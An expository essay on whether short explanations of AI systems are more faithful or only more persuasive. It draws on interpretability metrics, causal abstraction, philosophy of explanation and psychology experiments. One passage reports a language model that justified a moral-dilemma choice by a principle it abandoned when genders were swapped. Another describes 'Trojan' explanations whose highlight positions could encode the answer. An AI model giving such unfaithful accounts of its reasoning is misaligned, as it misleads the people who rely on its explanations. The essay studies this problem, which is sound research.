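# Is a concise explanation more faithful, or only more persuasive to humans?

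## What makes an explanation concise, faithful or persuasive

An explanation of an AI system is an account of why the system gave a particular output. It can be a heatmap laid over a photograph, a few words picked out of a document, a diagram of the system's components that carry out a task, or a few sentences. Researchers who produce explanations often prefer the shorter of two when both seem adequate. This may be because the shorter one describes the system's computation better, or simply because people like it more.

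The difference matters to anyone who has to act on an explanation but cannot inspect the system. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check, and the dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice. The court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that an algorithm alone is not a "sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation" and that the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that, under paragraph 59 of the judgment, a detailed step-by-step description is not sufficient either. American credit rules contain a similar tension. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on rejection notices, advises lenders that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.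 It also requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender scored and forbids leaving out any principal reason, so a lender with six principal reasons cannot follow the advice.

### Three properties and how they come apart

An explanation is more concise the fewer units it contains. Depending on the kind of explanation, these may be causes, pixels, active features, components, or tokens (the words and word-pieces that a language model reads and writes). An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the computation that produced the output. It is plausible, or persuasive, to the extent that it convinces people, whether or not it is faithful. The last two definitions follow Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), where they complain that researchers often conflate faithfulness and plausibility. They also argue that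 faithfulness comes in degrees, because an explanation approximates the system's reasoning and so loses information, which means it will diverge from that reasoning on some inputs. On that view, a short explanation can leave things out and still be faithful to a useful degree, depending on what it omits and whether the omission affects the system's behaviour.

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) draws an earlier version of this distinction, between descriptive explanations, which match the underlying system as closely as their format allows, and persuasive ones, which give up some of that match to suit the reader. Herman considers reducing complexity one of the most common ways to make an explanation persuasive. For example, researchers might imitate a complicated system with a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. If the tree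 is 40 questions deep, they might judge it too much for a human reader and remove everything below the tenth level. But Herman's definitions also allow a format with a built-in size limit, such as "trees of depth less than 10", and the most accurate tree within that limit counts as descriptive. So whether a short explanation is descriptive or persuasive depends on whether its maker chose the contents for accuracy or for appeal.

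Faithfulness and plausibility combine in all four ways:

- **Faithful and persuasive.** A lender automatically rejects anyone with a bad credit history at the same bank, and gives that as the reason.
- **Faithful and unpersuasive.** A scoring system marks an applicant down for "age of automobile". The CFPB commentary uses this very case, and the lender must disclose the reason even if its connection to creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant.
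- **Unfaithful and persuasive.** Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave the language model GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car kills four men if it drives on and four women if it swerves. The model chose to drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.
- **Unfaithful and unpersuasive.** Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that highlights random punctuation marks.

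An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation whenever its answer is wrong. Users will learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and will make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with the system's reasoning. People can also find an explanation convincing when the prediction is wrong. In *HIVE* (2021), a study of how people use explanations of image classifiers, participants found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the system reasoned.

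Language models make the problem worse because they write their own fluent explanations. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) argues that demand for user-friendly products pushes developers to make explanations more plausible, possibly at the expense of faithfulness.

### Networks, ablations and counterfactuals

Most of the systems in question are neural networks, which turn one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. The input, such as a sentence or a photograph, is first represented as numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the outcome on. The final layer produces the output, often a probability for each possible answer. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs improve. The numbers computed in the layers between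 input and output are the network's internal activity. Researchers who have the network can read all of these numbers, but the numbers are unlabeled and a single answer may involve billions of them, so a full printout would be perfectly faithful but useless to a reader.

An ablation removes or replaces part of the input or network to see how the output changes. A researcher can delete a word from a review, or set one component's activity to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input. If the output stays the same, the ablated part made no difference for that input and that replacement. It may still have contributed to the original output, because another part, called a backup, can take over when the first is ablated.

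A counterfactual is a related input that differs in some respect, and it can test what an explanation predicts. Mayne and colleagues give the example of two patients whose records differ only in age. If the model diagnoses heart disease in only one of them, age influenced the diagnosis, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

### Three ways to test for faithfulness

No one has a list of a network's true reasons to check an explanation against, so researchers test the explanation's consequences instead. In the three common kinds of test, they remove the parts that the explanation names, keep only those parts, or use the explanation to predict the network's behaviour on related inputs.

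DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for language systems, give formulas for removing and keeping. The explanation here is a rationale, a subset $r$ of the words in the input $x$. Write $m(x)_j$ for the probability that the model assigns to its predicted answer $j$. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

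The first score is the confidence lost when the rationale is removed, so a high value is good. If confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is 0.6. The second is the confidence lost when only the rationale is kept, so a value near zero is good. An explanation is sufficient if the parts it names are enough by themselves to reproduce the output. Agarwal and colleagues describe similar tests for explanations written in sentences. In one, researchers change something the explanation treats as unimportant and count how often the answer changes. In the other, they change something it treats as important and count how often the answer stays the same.

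These scores can differ sharply from human judgments. DeYoung and colleagues compared two ways of ranking the words in film reviews: attention weights, which a network computes as it combines words, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's answers on altered copies of the text. Attention weights agreed better with the words that human annotators had marked (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect). But removing LIME's top words reduced the network's confidence more, by 0.187 on average against 0.129 for attention, so LIME was more faithful by this measure.

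However, removal can give a score of zero to a word that the network used. If either of two words would be enough for the prediction, deleting one leaves the prediction unchanged. Removal works best when the parts of an input contribute independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identify behind many heatmap tests but do not endorse.

Highlighted words can be sufficient for a prediction without showing how the system reached it. In some two-stage systems, a selector picks out words and a predictor sees only those words, so the highlights are sufficient by construction. But the selector could determine the answer itself and encode it in its choice of highlights, for example by highlighting the start of the text for "positive" and the end for "negative". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call this a Trojan explanation.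 They trained a separate classifier to predict the system's decision from the positions of the highlights, without the words. On one set of film reviews, it was 69% accurate for one such system, where chance was 50%. The design doesn't rule out such a code, but this result doesn't prove that the predictor used one.

Both tests also reward length. A rationale that contains the whole input gets a perfect sufficiency score because keeping only the rationale changes nothing, and removing it leaves the model with no input. The scores therefore put shorter explanations at a disadvantage unless the researcher holds length fixed. DeYoung and colleagues did so by removing set percentages of the words, from the top 1% to the top 50%, and averaging the results.

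The third family looks at what an observer can do with the explanation. Simulatability is how well an observer who has seen an explanation can predict the system's behaviour on related inputs. Raw accuracy is a poor measure of it, because an observer might have guessed well anyway. Mayne and colleagues therefore measure normalized simulatability gain:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

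The denominator is the most the observer's accuracy could have risen. An observer who goes from 70% to 79% has gained 9 points out of a possible 30, an NSG of 0.3. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative value means it made the observer's predictions worse.

They applied the measure to 18 language models on 7,000 question-counterfactual pairs, taken from data on heart disease, income, moral dilemmas and four other subjects. The inputs in each pair differed in at most two features, except in the moral dilemmas, which the researchers built separately. Five language models, some of them among the 18, acted as observers. Every model's explanations of its own answers helped the observers predict its behavior, with gains of 11% to 37%. But 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. Because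 the measure is an average, a model can score well and still give a bad explanation in the case a particular reader cares about.

The choice of counterfactuals also matters a great deal, because if they are too far from the original question, the observer needs facts that the explanation never covered. Mayne and colleagues cite a model that compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea and outputs that the hummingbird is heavier. Asking whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill then tests the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight.

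A more fundamental limit is that prediction tests behaviour, and two systems can behave alike while computing differently. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. They take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, which seems fair. But explanations from a model with no access to the original model's computation still produced most of the gain.

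### A true explanation that misleads

A small example shows how an explanation can do well on these tests and still leave its reader wrong. A lender's system approves a loan when the applicant has no past default and has either high income or high savings:

$$\text{approve} = \text{no default} \wedge (\text{high income} \vee \text{high savings})$$

An applicant with all three is approved. The lender explains: "high income and no default".

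This explanation is a sufficient reason in the strict sense defined by Darwiche and Hirth (2020) in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*. The two facts guarantee approval whatever the savings are, and removing either one loses the guarantee. The explanation is therefore also minimal, meaning that no part can be removed without breaking it, though minimality comes in several strengths. It is not complete, because a complete explanation includes every part that affects the output, even parts that matter only when others fail, as savings do here.

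Now take a reader who treats the explanation as the whole rule, and expects approval only for people with high income and no default.

| No past default | High income | High savings | System | Reader expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve | **deny** |
| yes | no | no | deny | deny |
| no | either | either | deny | deny |

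The last row covers four kinds of applicant, so there are eight in all, and the reader predicts the decision correctly for seven. The reader does less well on what the applicant probably wants to know, which is what would happen if one thing about their own situation changed. The reader is right about two of the three possible changes: a default would lead to rejection, and losing the savings would not. The reader also expects losing the income to lead to rejection, but the applicant would still be approved because of the savings.

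The removal and keeping tests do not detect the error. Removing both named facts makes the system deny the loan, which gives the highest possible comprehensiveness score. Keeping both and removing the savings still leads to approval, which gives a perfect sufficiency score. The simulatability result depends on which counterfactuals are tested. Suppose an observer without the explanation expects the system to approve every similar applicant. Across the other seven kinds of applicant, this observer predicts two outcomes correctly without the explanation and six with it, so the NSG is 0.8. Across the three that differ in only one fact, the observer predicts two correctly either way, so the NSG is zero.

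The short account states nothing false, but it omits savings, and the reader draws a false inference from the omission. Darwiche and Hirth discuss a similar case, in which an applicant named Greg passed a college's entrance exam and met two further conditions, either of which was enough when combined with the exam. They would let the college call each pair of facts *a* reason for admission. They reserve "because" for decisions with only one sufficient reason, so by their definition we can't say that the lender approved this loan "because of high income and no default". Ordinary speakers are not so strict. In *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024) say that human explanations are normally selective, meaning that they name only some of the causes. For example, someone who says that eating less beef helps the climate because cattle emit methane is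 not denying that ranching also clears forests.

A reader might treat a partial list of reasons as a full one because people expect speakers to include whatever is relevant. The philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, as *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) summarises it, asks speakers to give as much information as the purpose requires and no more. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviews the view that the same expectations apply to explanations. On that view, if a lender explains a decision without mentioning savings, the reader will assume savings didn't matter, since a cooperative lender would have mentioned them otherwise.

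Experiments confirm that people read more into an explanation than its words contain. In *Inference From Explanation*, by Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, participants heard only that one event happened because of another. If they also knew whether the cause was usual or unusual, they inferred whether two causes were needed together or each was enough alone, which is the inference the loan applicant gets wrong.

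Readers may also neglect evidence that would correct them. In *Show and tell*, Nam, Hughes and colleagues asked people to work out the wiring of a three-part device. Some watched it run, some received true but not always informative explanations, and some had both. People who had both did no better than those who had only explanations, although an ideal reasoner would have gained from the extra evidence. For 48 of the 53 people who had both, a model that ignored the observations fitted their answers better than one that used them.

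Children may make a similar inference. *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* describes experiments by Bonawitz and colleagues in which a teacher demonstrated one function of a toy that had several. The children focused on that function and did not look for others, while children who saw no demonstration were more likely to find them. But *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* points to later work in which a teacher's open-ended questions conveyed information without discouraging exploration.

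Jacovi and Goldberg include this kind of inference in their account of a good explanation. They argue that an explanation must describe the causes correctly and also fit the behaviour that people will expect of the system after reading it, a combination they call aligned faithfulness. The loan explanation describes the causes correctly but doesn't meet the second requirement.

The lender could easily fix this explanation by adding "high savings would have done instead of high income". It could also explain what would have to change for the decision to change. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) defines necessary reasons as the smallest sets of facts that are essential to a decision. Here there are two, "no default" on its own and "high income and high savings" as a pair. The pair is as short as the original explanation, and it shows that high savings also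 supported the decision, which the original leaves out. The CJEU has similarly suggested that companies tell people how far different data would have led to a different result. With three facts, a lender can state the whole rule in a sentence. This isn't possible for larger systems, because a single decision can have, as Darwiche and Hirth note, a very large number of sufficient reasons, and whoever writes the explanation has to choose among them.

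## Why a simpler account might be closer to the truth

Scientists often choose the simpler of two theories that fit the evidence, a habit known as Ockham's razor. Simpler theories are easier to remember, use and test. But in the abstract of his lecture *When is the simpler theory better?*, the philosopher Elliott Sober says that the hard problem is why a theory's simplicity should matter for deciding what the world is like. If it does matter, people who prefer explanations with few causes have a good reason to. There are three arguments that it does, from probability, data compression and the statistics of prediction, and each works well for choosing between hypotheses about something hidden. A neural network is different, because anyone who has it can inspect it.

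### Choosing between hypotheses

Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and gets six heads. One hypothesis is that the coin is fair. A more flexible one is that it has some unknown bias $p$, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. The two hypotheses give six heads these probabilities:

$$P(6 \mid \text{fair}) = \binom{10}{6}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} \approx 0.205$$

$$P(6 \mid \text{any bias}) = \int_0^1 \binom{10}{6} p^6 (1-p)^4 \, dp = \tfrac{1}{11} \approx 0.091$$

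A fair coin has a probability of about 0.21 of landing heads six times in ten flips. The flexible hypothesis gives that result a probability of 1/11, because it makes all eleven possible counts, from no heads to ten, equally probable. Under Bayes's rule, the odds between two hypotheses are multiplied by the ratio of these probabilities, so six heads improve the odds of a fair coin by a factor of about 2.3. This doesn't require assuming that simple hypotheses are more likely to begin with. The fair-coin hypothesis gains because it puts most of its probability on counts near five, and the result was near five.

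Nine heads favour the flexible hypothesis over the simpler one by a factor of about 9.3. The probability of that result is about 0.0098 if the coin is fair and still 0.091 if it could have any bias.

The best objection to this argument is that it favours hypotheses that make definite predictions, which are not always the simplest ones. "This coin lands heads 60% of the time" is as short as "this coin lands heads 50% of the time", and it gives a higher probability to six heads in ten tosses (0.251) than the fair-coin hypothesis does. A Bayesian can reasonably reply that there are many possible biases, so each deserves only a small share of the initial probability. But the preference for a fair coin then depends partly on how someone divided up that probability.

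The principle of minimum description length replaces probabilities with a count of bits. Imagine sending some data to a person who must be able to reconstruct it exactly. The message first states a hypothesis $H$ and then whatever else the receiver needs to recover the data $D$:

$$\text{total length} = L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

The best hypothesis is the one that gives the shortest total message, counting both the bits that state the hypothesis and the bits that encode the data using it. Suppose the data are a record of 100 coin tosses, in order. If the sender treats the coin as fair, each toss takes one bit and the message is 100 bits long. The sender can instead state the coin's bias to the nearest tenth, which takes about 3.5 bits because there are eleven possible values, and then use a code suited to that bias. If 60 of the tosses were heads, the tosses now take 97.1 bits and the total is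 100.6, slightly longer than the fair-coin message. If 90 were heads, the tosses take 46.9 bits and the total is 50.4, about half the length of the fair-coin message.

Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober gave the third argument in 1994. Measurements contain random noise, and a model with many adjustable parameters can fit the noise as well as the pattern, which is called overfitting. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through ten measurements. If the true relationship is roughly a straight line, however, the curve will usually predict the eleventh measurement worse than a line would. Forster and Sober relied on a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which under certain assumptions estimates how well a fitted model will predict new data:

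$$\text{score} = \log(\text{likelihood of the best fit}) - k$$

Here $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters, so an extra parameter must raise the log-likelihood by more than one to be worth including. But this argument concerns prediction. A simple model can predict better than a complicated one even when the researcher knows the truth is complicated, so a good score is no evidence that the omitted factors are absent.

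All three methods score simplicity together with fit. If a hypothesis omits a cause that affects the data, the effects of that cause show up as unexplained error, which counts against the hypothesis. In the previous section's lender example, the short explanation leaves out high savings as an alternative to high income. Suppose we want to send a record of 1,000 decisions to someone who already has the applicants' details, and the eight kinds of applicant are equally common. The short explanation gets one decision in eight wrong, and it takes about 540 bits to say which ones. Adding "or high savings" to the rule might take 20 bits. Even if the short explanation were wrong about only one applicant in a hundred, the corrections would take about 80 bits. But if the record contains only the decision about the original applicant, who had high income and high savings, the short explanation makes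 no errors and gives the shortest message. So under the same principle, whether the explanation should mention savings depends on which decisions it has to cover.

### A mechanism that is already known

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that, in an obvious sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a neural network, because the weights and the functions that combine them account for every output. This changes what we can infer from simplicity. The fair-coin hypothesis and its rival cannot both be true, and we have to use the tosses to infer which is. If a researcher cuts an explanation of a network from fifty components to ten, the short and long versions are not rivals in this way. The other forty components exist, and the researcher can measure what they do. Leaving them out of the explanation doesn't make them any less likely to affect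 the output.

The overfitting argument is also somewhat weaker for neural networks, because a network that runs twice on the same input with the same settings produces essentially the same internal numbers, so there is little measurement noise to fit. Researchers can still overfit to their choice of inputs. Someone who studies a hundred prompts may include a component in their explanation that matters only because of how those prompts are worded, and a shorter explanation without it may better predict the network's behavior on new prompts.

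Researchers also have to choose between rival explanations when they propose an algorithm that the network might be carrying out, because they can't read the algorithm directly from the weights. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which two research teams studied the same algorithmic task and gave explanations of the same model that both seemed valid but proposed inconsistent mechanisms. The Bayesian argument does apply here, with experiments on the network in place of the coin tosses. It gives researchers a reason to prefer an algorithm that makes definite predictions and gets them right, but it doesn't justify ignoring a component whose effect they have measured. For that, they need some account of which details matter.

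### Leaving out what makes no difference

In *Depth*, an essay on his book of the same name, Strevens (2011) argues that a good explanation tells the least detailed causal story that still guarantees the event, or at least makes it highly probable. To find that story, we start with a description of the causes detailed enough to entail the event, then delete every statement the entailment doesn't need and weaken the others as far as possible. For a broken window, "a 2.1-kilogram brick hit the glass at 9 metres per second" might become "something heavy hit the glass hard", because the exact mass affects how the window breaks but not whether it breaks.

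On this view, leaving out details can make an explanation better as well as easier to read. The standard explanation of why a gas's pressure rises as its volume falls (Boyle's law) assumes that molecules are infinitely small and never collide. Real molecules do collide, but Strevens argues that collisions make no difference to whether the law holds and that ignoring them helps to communicate this. Extra detail can also mislead. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson, rather than because it was red, wrongly suggests that the bird would have ignored a scarlet one.

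The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* notes that weakening an explanation can go too far, since "a rock or a sonic boom hit the window" also entails that it broke. Strevens excludes such combinations by requiring the grouped processes to be close to one another in terms of fundamental physics, a condition some critics find vague. He lets scientists presuppose lower-level detail rather than spell it out, but he regards an explanation that includes it as deeper. Potochnik (2011) replies in *Explanation and Understanding* that leaving this detail out improves explanations.

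A more serious problem for explanations of AI systems is that deletion can produce different explanations of the same decision. For the loan applicant, it can leave either high income or high savings, and Strevens's procedure doesn't determine which the lender should keep.

*Should Explanations Omit the Details?* avoids this problem by separating the facts of a case from the conditional statement that links them to the outcome. Suppose Bob's cough annoys a conductor who would have been annoyed by anyone's cough. The best explanation keeps the detail in the facts ("Bob coughed") and drops it from the conditional ("if anyone coughs, the conductor is annoyed"). The broader conditional is more informative than one about Bob because it covers more cases. On this view, omitting details is good only when it makes an explanation more informative. The lender would therefore state all three facts about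 the applicant and then the full rule. This explanation would be longer than the lender's original one, but it wouldn't mislead.

Carl Craver and David Kaplan approach the question by considering how much detail an explanation needs. They are mechanists, philosophers who explain how a system works by describing its parts and their organisation. Craver called the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse a "mechanism sketch" because it gave a role to channels that open and close in the cell membrane but did not say how the molecules make this happen. Critics took him to mean that more relevant detail always makes an explanation better, and replied that omitting detail can improve an explanation or at least do no harm.

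Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, reject that reading of the mechanists. They cite Craver and Kaplan for the position that an explanatory model need not describe every detail of the mechanism, and that adding details doesn't in itself make it more explanatory. The details that matter are the relevant ones, and they define a factor as relevant if intervening to change it would change the thing to be explained. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver also accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons to leave things out. Leaving things out for those reasons doesn't make the explanation truer.

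Craver and Kaplan need to say where relevant detail ends, which is difficult because almost everything makes a difference to something. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mechanists prefer to explain a gas in terms of molecules rather than pressure and temperature, but they don't usually demand the exact forces between molecules. Yet varying those forces would change some of the gas's behaviour. One possible answer uses an idea from the philosopher James Woodward. If we know a gas's temperature and volume, the positions of individual molecules add almost nothing to a prediction of its pressure, so we can leave them out when explaining pressure, though not when explaining the path of one molecule.

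Strevens thinks that leaving out detail can improve an explanation, while Craver and Kaplan mostly think that it can be acceptable. They agree that this depends on whether the detail makes a difference to what is being explained. Researchers can check this by experiment in a neural network.

### Testing an omission by intervention

Geiger and colleagues provide an exact version of the check, called causal abstraction. The low-level model $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, with its neurons as variables. The high-level model $\mathcal{H}$ is a short algorithm with only a few variables. An alignment states which neurons correspond to each variable of the algorithm and how to translate their values. An intervention sets chosen variables to chosen values, whatever their usual causes would have made them. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if, for every intervention $I$ that has a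 counterpart in the algorithm,

$$\tau(\text{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_I)) = \text{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(I)})$$

We must get the same result whether we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result with $\tau$ (left), or translate the intervention with $\omega$, apply it to the algorithm and run that (right). The algorithm may be simpler than the network because it can drop variables, merge several variables into one, or merge several values into one, as "red" merges crimson and scarlet.

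In the worked example, a network receives four shapes in two pairs and should output "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two answers. In the network's first hidden layer, four neurons correspond to the check on the first pair and four others to the check on the second.

To test this account, a researcher can run the network on *triangle, triangle, triangle, square*. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the output is "false". The researcher then replaces the values of the first four neurons with their values on an input whose first pair is *square, pentagon*. If the network implements the algorithm, its output should change to "true", because both pairs now count as "different". This swap is called an interchange intervention, and interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for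 which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Geiger and colleagues set this network's weights by hand to implement the algorithm, so the example demonstrates the method but is not evidence about trained networks.

The algorithm leaves out the neurons in later hidden layers, even though the computation passes through them. This omission doesn't matter as long as researchers intervene only on the inputs and on the eight neurons that correspond to the two checks, because those eight determine what the later neurons do. But the algorithm can't be used to predict the effect of ablating a later neuron.

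So an omission is harmless only for a stated set of interventions, and only if the shorter account gives the right result under all of them. The lender's short explanation meets this test if savings stay low and only the other two facts vary, but it fails if the set includes taking away the original applicant's high income.

The right set of interventions depends on what the reader wants to do. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compares a loan applicant with a scientist studying a model of protein interactions. The applicant needs a fairly short list of changes, all of which would alter the decision. Omissions matter more to the scientist, who may accept a longer list with some false leads to avoid missing a real interaction. Subhash and colleagues define compactness by the effort an explanation demands of its reader and treat it as separate from faithfulness,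 noting that the two are often in tension.

Short accounts of large networks will rarely match them exactly, so Geiger and colleagues also define approximate abstraction. The researcher chooses a measure of how similar the two results are, a probability distribution over interventions, and a way of summarising the scores, such as the average. These choices can hide an omission. The lender's explanation scores 7/8 when averaged over the eight kinds of applicant. If people with high savings and low income are rare in the distribution, it scores close to 1, although it is just as wrong about them. Some earlier work on approximate abstraction uses the largest error instead of the average, and by that standard the explanation fails under both distributions.

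The main objection to causal abstraction is that the alignment, the translation between network and algorithm, can do the computation itself if researchers may make it as complicated as they like. The network will then seem to implement an algorithm that it doesn't. Researchers can guard against this by allowing only simple translations, or by counting the translation as part of the explanation, so that a short algorithm with a very long translation doesn't qualify as concise. Another limitation is that interchange interventions only put neurons into states that some input produces, which, as Geiger and colleagues note, greatly narrows the range of interventions. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well the algorithm describes the network in the unusual states that ablations can create.

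### Simplicity as an explanatory virtue

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue directly that simplicity is a sign of truth in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains networks by their internal mechanisms. They call a property an explanatory virtue if it reliably indicates truth, and an explanatory value if it is something that researchers prize in practice. Their list of virtues comes from four traditions in the philosophy of science. For deciding between explanations, they rank three virtues as most important: simplicity, fruitfulness (success on data that was not available when the explanation was made) and being hard to vary. An explanation $E$ is hard to vary if no small edit to it would improve the score

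$$hv(E) = \log(\text{Acc}(E)) - k(E)$$

where $\text{Acc}(E)$ is the probability of the observed data given the explanation and $k(E)$ is its complexity. The score has the same form as Akaike's. An omission raises it only if the reduction in complexity is larger than the loss in accuracy, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi are not recommending brevity at any price. They say themselves that accuracy and simplicity may have to be traded off.

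The weak point is the complexity measure $k$, because different measures can rank explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe three: the number of entities in the explanation, its description length in bits, and its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that could generate it. The first ten thousand digits of pi take up a lot of space if written out, but a short program can produce them. Counting entities gives an intricate component and a trivial one the same weight. For sparse autoencoders, the choice between counting active features and measuring description length affects which size of feature dictionary looks best.

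The choice of measure also affects whether the subtraction makes sense. If accuracy and complexity are both measured in bits, researchers can subtract one from the other. But if complexity is a number of components, they have to decide how much accuracy each component is worth, and different choices will favour different explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that how best to measure simplicity for interpretability is an open question. Until someone settles it, researchers can't properly test the claim that simpler explanations of networks are more likely to be true.

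*Should Explanations Omit the Details?* also gives a reason to doubt that the qualities of a good explanation make it more probable. An informative claim can be wrong in more ways than a cautious one. "Any cough annoys the conductor" is more informative than "Bob's cough annoys the conductor", so it is less probable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that they value precision together with accuracy, and that a precise explanation deserves more credit for passing a test because a vague one would pass anyway, as the fair coin did with six heads. This seems right, but it only applies to explanations that someone has tested.

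Compact proofs, the method that Ayonrinde and Jaburi find most promising, includes a test of this kind. Researchers use an explanation to prove that the network's accuracy on a task is at least a certain figure. Running the network on every possible input would give the exact accuracy, but this takes the most computation. A good explanation lets them skip much of that work. If the explanation ignores a part of the network that matters, the proof must still allow for the worst effect that part could have, so the guaranteed accuracy falls.

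Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that Gross and colleagues (2024) found that faithful mechanistic explanations led to shorter proofs and tighter guarantees. This is evidence of a link between faithfulness and brevity, but it doesn't show that short explanations are faithful. Shortening a proof without understanding the network better tends to weaken the proof's guarantee. When Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote, nobody knew how to get informative guarantees of this kind for much larger models.

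## How people judge explanations with one cause or several

The argument from probability favours simple hypotheses when someone must choose between rival explanations of something hidden. Psychologists have studied such choices, mostly with invented diseases and machines so that participants can't rely on what they already know. In most of these experiments, the simpler explanation is the one with fewer causes. People often prefer it even when it is less probable, so their preference isn't a fair guide to the truth, although this depends heavily on how the experimenter presents the problem.

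### One disease or two

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to diagnose Treda, an alien with sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease always causes both symptoms, a second causes only the soreness, and a third causes only the spots. Nothing else causes either symptom, so Treda has either the first disease or the other two. When asked for the "most satisfying" explanation without being told how common the diseases were, 96% of participants chose the single disease. This choice is reasonable because, if all three diseases are about equally rare, having one is more likely than having two.

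In her second experiment, Lombrozo told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In one condition, 50 aliens had the disease that causes both symptoms, and 268 and 280 had the other two. If those two occur independently, the probabilities are

$$P(\text{one disease}) = \frac{50}{750} \approx 0.067$$

$$P(\text{two diseases}) = \frac{268}{750} \times \frac{280}{750} \approx 0.133$$

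So about 50 aliens have the single disease and about 100 have the pair. Both symptoms always appear in either case, so the two-disease explanation is twice as likely. Even so, 67% of participants in this condition found the single-disease explanation more satisfying.

The table gives the results for five of the eight conditions. Lombrozo compares people's choices with those of a group that chooses each explanation in proportion to its probability. People who wanted to be right as often as possible would choose two diseases in every row except the first.

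| Odds, one disease to two | Aliens with the single disease | Expected aliens with the pair | Benchmark choices of the single disease | Actual choices of the single disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:1 | 50 | 3 | 94% | 94% |
| 9:10 | 50 | 56 | 47% | 89% |
| 2:3 | 50 | 73 | 41% | 61% |
| 1:2 | 50 | 100 | 33% | 67% |
| 1:10 | 50 | 504 | 9% | 39% |

Each condition had only 18 participants, so the percentage for each is rough. Lombrozo fitted a curve to all eight conditions and found that the group responded to changes in the odds about as much as it should have, but started out favouring the single disease by a factor of about four (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6). In the condition worked out above, this changes the odds of one disease against two from 1:2 to 2:1, which matches the 67% who chose one disease. By this estimate, the group would split evenly only when two diseases were about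 four times as likely as one. The factor describes the group and not necessarily any person in it, since each participant made only one choice, from one set of figures.

Most participants knew how to do the arithmetic. On the next page, 69% correctly solved a problem that required the same kind of multiplication, and these participants were not significantly more likely than the others to have chosen two diseases.

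Most of the preference for a single disease disappeared when participants were told how many aliens had each pair of diseases. In Lombrozo's fourth experiment, where two diseases were one and a half times as likely as one, only 17% of participants given this information chose the single disease, compared with 61% at the same odds without it. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one made less difference, with 46% still choosing the single disease, which was not significantly below 61%. So participants seem to have used simplicity to judge probability when the real figure took some work to find, and most probably did not knowingly choose a less likely explanation.

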